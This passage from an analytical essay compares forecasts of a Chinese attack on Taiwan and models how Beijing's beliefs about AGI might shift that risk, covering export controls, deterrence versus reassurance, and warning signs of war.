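| casens | October 2025 | Will China launch a full-scale invasion by 2028? | 883 forecasters | 12% |
| Manifold | May 2026 | Will China launch a full-scale invasion before 2030? | 938 traders | 32% |
| Metaculus | June 2025 | Will China engage in a full-scale blockade before 2030, or before 2035? | 90 forecasters | 40% and 70% |
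| RAND Forecasting Initiative | November 2025 | Will the PLA invade, blockade or attack the main island in the next six months? | Not stated | 1% |
| Aylward and colleagues | November–December 2025 | Will China try to take Taiwan by force within ten years? | 447 respondents | 70% agree |
| Lin and colleagues | December 2025 | Is the risk of a US-China conflict over Taiwan in the next three years higher than a year ago? | 79 respondents | 41% higher, 35% the same, 24% lower |
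| Stares | November 2025 | How likely is a severe cross-strait crisis involving the United States in 2026? | About 620 respondents | Even chance |

The Metaculus forecast implies a risk of invasion of about 6 percent a year for 2026 and 2027, and Manifold's implies about 10 percent a year until 2030. RAND's forecast is only about 2 percent a year, even though it also covers blockades and smaller attacks. But these forecasts are closer than they look, because the Metaculus forecasters gave an invasion only a 0.5 percent chance in the last ten weeks of 2025, so they too expected most of the danger to come later.

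The Atlantic Council's 70 percent is the share of respondents who agreed that China would use force, not the probability that it will. If every respondent had thought force 55 percent likely, all of them could have agreed. *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?* (von Sydow, 2024) found a similar contrast in predictions from 2013 to 2023. Many experts expected China to use some kind of force within ten years, yet forecasters rated the overall risk of war as low.

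Survey answers also change quickly. According to the Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2034*, the share of respondents who expected an attack within ten years fell from 70 to 50 percent in one year. It rose to 65 percent in *Welcome to 2035* and returned to 70 percent a year later. China's power and aims can hardly have changed that much from year to year. Defense Priorities, a think tank that questioned 51 specialists in early 2025, values such surveys partly because they reveal which assumptions experts accept.

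Forecasts also depend on how they define an invasion. Struct's *Will China invade Taiwan by end of 2026?* tracks a contract on the betting site Polymarket, where nearly 34,000 people had traded about $25 million by April 2026. The contract counts any offensive to seize an inhabited island that Taiwan governs, even tiny Kinmen, but not a blockade with no attempt to take territory.

Most of these forecasts are about a year old, and Xi has since removed his top general and met Trump three times. US officials now consider an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely, partly because Beijing wants to see who wins Taiwan's next election, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US officials deem Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely before 2028, sources say*. One official expected 2028 to become "pretty sporty" if the DPP won again. If the officials are right, forecasters should lower their figures for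 2027 and perhaps raise them for later years.

None of the questions in the table mentions AI. Stares left out technological trends because their effects are too hard to judge over a single year. Aylward and colleagues did ask about AGI, which 58 percent of their respondents expected by 2036, but they reported the answer separately from the one on Taiwan.

Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, came closer. They collected 362 responses for the Council on Foreign Relations between April and June 2026. Respondents thought that military AI makes war between great powers more likely, through rushed decisions, faster cyberattacks and loss of control. The survey also covered how a US-China conflict would affect AI, but not whether fear of AGI could cause one.

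*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* points out that most AI forecasters, by contrast, assume any war over Taiwan would be largely about AI, though Xi could easily attack for older reasons first. Leaders who had ignored AGI might then start taking it seriously during the war, and the essay predicts that attacks on fabs and data centres would follow.

A forecasting site could fill part of the gap by asking for the chance of an invasion by 2032 if China starts a central AGI project before 2028, and the chance if it doesn't. Even a large difference between the answers would not prove that AGI was the cause, because a government preparing for war might start such a project anyway.

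### Averaging over possible beliefs

Until someone asks such questions, analysts have to start from assumptions. The table gives invented figures for the risk of an attack, meaning a blockade or an invasion, under three beliefs that China's leaders might hold. The figure is slightly lower for leaders who want AGI but expect to keep up, because a war would interrupt their progress.

| What China's leaders believe | Yearly risk of attack | First set of weights | Adds to total | Second set of weights | Adds to total |
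|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is an ordinary general-purpose technology | 1% | 70% | 0.70 | 50% | 0.50 |
| AGI is a great prize, but China can keep up | 0.8% | 22% | 0.18 | 20% | 0.16 |
| The United States may gain a decisive lead | 4% | 8% | 0.32 | 30% | 1.20 |
| Total | | 100% | **1.2%** | 100% | **1.9%** |

If we knew that the leaders saw AI as an ordinary technology, the yearly risk would be 1 percent. With the first set of weights, AGI raises it to about 1.2 percent, so most of the risk would exist without AGI. But the fearful belief accounts for more than a quarter of the total, even though there is only an 8 percent chance that the leaders hold it. With the second set, the fearful belief accounts for almost two-thirds. If the leaders' beliefs never changed, the chance of an attack within ten years would be about 11 percent with the first set of weights and 16 percent with the second.

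The 4 percent is the least certain number, because no government has faced a rival about to build AGI. If the true figure were 1.5 percent, the first total would fall to 1.0 percent, and AGI would make no difference overall. If it were 15 percent, the total would be 2.1 percent.

The risk of war also depends on how fear of AGI combines with other motives. In the table, fear of an American lead raises the annual risk from 1 to 4 percent, which could mean that it quadruples the risk or that it adds three percentage points. If the ordinary risk is instead 6 percent a year, as on Metaculus, and the fear quadruples it, moving from the first set of weights to the second raises the total from about 7 to 11 percent. If the fear adds three points, the same move raises the total only from 6.2 to 6.9 percent. The inequality for preventive war suggests that the effect is closer to multiplication, because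 a new fear is most likely to change the decision of a leader who is already close to attacking.

The average of 1.2 percent can also give a false sense of precision. Xi presumably leans towards one of these beliefs, so on these figures the real risk is 0.8, 1 or 4 percent. Outsiders would also learn little from a few quiet years, because five years without an attack would only reduce the chance that the leaders hold the fearful belief from 8 percent to about 7.

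### How outsiders can change what Beijing believes

American officials may be leading Beijing to fear AGI. Matt Sheehan told Thompson that Bessent's warning about losing to China in AI rests on the idea that a superintelligence could destroy a rival's cyber and nuclear capabilities and leave it permanently subservient. A Chinese official who applied the same reasoning to the United States would hold the most dangerous belief in the table. Xi may discount such warnings as a way to win money for American AI companies or fend off regulation, but that will be harder if American policy matches them.

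Export controls are stronger evidence of what Washington believes, because the United States gives up chip sales to enforce them. Tighter controls could persuade Xi that AGI is decisive and that the Americans mean to keep it for themselves. They would also slow the PLA's work on AI, which would benefit Taiwan. Looser controls would suggest that Washington regards chips as ordinary goods, as did Trump's decision to allow H200 sales in return for a share of the revenue. But if Xi thought he had won the concession by threatening to withhold rare earths, he might conclude that pressuring Washington works.

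AI breakthroughs may alarm Beijing less than Americans expect. Sheehan told Thompson that Americans immediately ask whether each safety incident or solved mathematical problem means AGI is close, while China's political leaders look at the same evidence without that conclusion in mind. They seem more impressed by a model that could be used directly against China, as Mythos could.

AlphaGo's victories over leading Go players in 2016 and 2017 caused a sensation in China and probably helped win support for the 2017 AI plan, though officials were already drafting it before the second match. The effect of a new American breakthrough would depend largely on how quickly Chinese companies could match it. If they did so within months, the breakthrough could strengthen the belief that China can keep up.

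Moving fabs out of Taiwan could raise or lower the risk of war. It would give a leader who feared AGI less reason to attack, but it would also give the United States less reason to defend the island, which would matter to Xi even if he had no interest in AGI.

In the table, the move might cut the risk of war from 4 to 2 percent if the leaders hold the fearful belief, but raise it from 1 to 1.3 percent if they hold the ordinary one. The first set of weights makes the ordinary belief much more likely, so the total risk would rise slightly.

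### Firmness or reassurance?

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the American political scientist Robert Jervis contrasted two models of how wars start. In the deterrence model, one side wants to expand and looks for weakness, so concessions encourage it, as British and French concessions at Munich in 1938 encouraged Hitler. In the spiral model, both sides mainly want to be safe, but each mistakes the other's precautions for preparations to attack and responds by taking more precautions itself, as the European powers arguably did before 1914. Threats can prevent a war in the first situation and cause one in the second. Governments often can't tell which situation they are in, partly because each assumes that its own peaceful intentions are obvious.

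Beijing's position partly fits both the deterrence model and the spiral model. It fits the first because Beijing wants to change Taiwan's status, and the second because Beijing is behind in AI and may fear what the leading country will do.

The case for firmness is that Xi may already doubt American resolve. Of the specialists Lin and colleagues surveyed, 68 percent thought Beijing saw the United States as less committed to defending Taiwan than a year earlier, and 77 percent thought Beijing expected Washington to make at least minor concessions on its Taiwan policy. More reassurance could convince Xi that an attack would carry little risk.

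Markus Garlauskas, a former US intelligence official quoted by Aylward and colleagues, notes that many respondents expected China to attack even though they also expected the United States to have the world's strongest armed forces. They evidently do not think overall strength is enough to deter China. Garlauskas recommends better intelligence to give early warning, forces in position to win the first battle, and a plan for a long war. With these measures in place, China would lose more by attacking, whatever Xi believes about AGI.

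The case for reassurance is strongest if Xi fears an American lead. If he expects to be at Washington's mercy in five years, new American missiles near Taiwan may convince him that he has little time left to act. Making war more damaging for China would not stop him if he expected peace to be worse. Liu similarly complains that the 2027 countdown influences military budgets and deployments even if nobody in Beijing has chosen that date.

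The same American decision can look like reassurance or weakness. In July 2025 the Trump administration reportedly refused to let President Lai stop in New York on his way to Latin America, though Taipei denies that this was why he cancelled the trip. Liu treats such decisions as a sign of how much Washington wants to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. Xi could have concluded from the refusal that Washington would not encourage Taiwanese independence, which should calm him, or equally that it gives way under pressure.

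Washington can combine deterrence with reassurance. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in the 1960s that a threat works only if the other side also expects to be safe when it complies. For Taiwan, that means supplying weapons while continuing to withhold support for formal independence. For AI, it means exchanging warnings about incidents and no longer describing the technology as a route to domination. Dropping that language would not weaken Taiwan's defences. But Washington can't easily prove that it would never exploit a decisive lead, so reassurance about AI would probably work better on a leader who was starting to worry about that than on one who was already convinced it would happen.

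### Signs that would change the estimate

Any sign of a change in Beijing's beliefs or plans could have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | What it might mean | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A central project that takes chips and researchers from several companies | Leaders want AGI quickly enough to disrupt their own industry | They may only be making better use of scarce chips |
| A text under Xi's name that calls AGI decisive | He has adopted the belief behind preventive war | He may want officials to spend more on research |
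| Chip stockpiling | Beijing expects a war to cut off supplies | Companies also hoard chips when they expect tighter export controls |
| Leading companies stop publishing their models | Beijing thinks a lead in AI is worth hiding | The companies may need revenue, or officials may fear hackers |
| Ships, fuel and medical supplies gather near the strait | An attack may be close | It may be an exercise or a bluff, and reveals nothing about AGI |

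Most of these signs should change the estimate only modestly. Suppose Xi published an article calling AGI decisive, and that he would be three times as likely to do so if he feared an American lead than if he did not. The chance that he feared an American lead would rise from 8 to about 21 percent, and the yearly risk of attack from 1.2 to about 1.6 percent. Publications by scientists should count for much less. Thompson reports that Chinese researchers are writing more papers about "L5" AI, which could govern its own self-improvement, but this is evidence of what interests researchers rather than what Xi believes.

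Chip purchases are hard to interpret because Chinese companies have feared new American restrictions for years. A sudden end to Beijing's own limits on Nvidia imports would be more informative. Even then, analysts would want to know whether the chips went into a few very large data centres or into reserve for a long war.

War preparations are the best evidence that an attack is near, but many of them have been under way for years. The essay on war timelines mentions landing exercises with civilian vehicle ferries, and barges that resemble the artificial harbours the Allies used in Normandy in 1944. Analysts should look for departures from the usual pattern, such as dozens of ferries leaving their commercial routes for weeks. They might get less warning of a blockade, because China is holding exercises around Taiwan more and more often and, as the essay notes, could quickly turn an exercise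 into a blockade.

The purges are probably the most ambiguous sign. Only 13 percent of the specialists Lin and colleagues surveyed thought the purges had damaged the PLA enough to prevent China from using significant force within two years, though they answered before Zhang Youxia lost his post in January. The Estonian research institute ICDS (2026) does not expect the PLA to be ready to attack Taiwan in the near term, but it raises the possibility that Zhang was removed because he considered an immediate attack infeasible and preferred 2035 to 2027 as a target. If so, Xi weakened the PLA for a few years but also removed a general who might have advised him against war.
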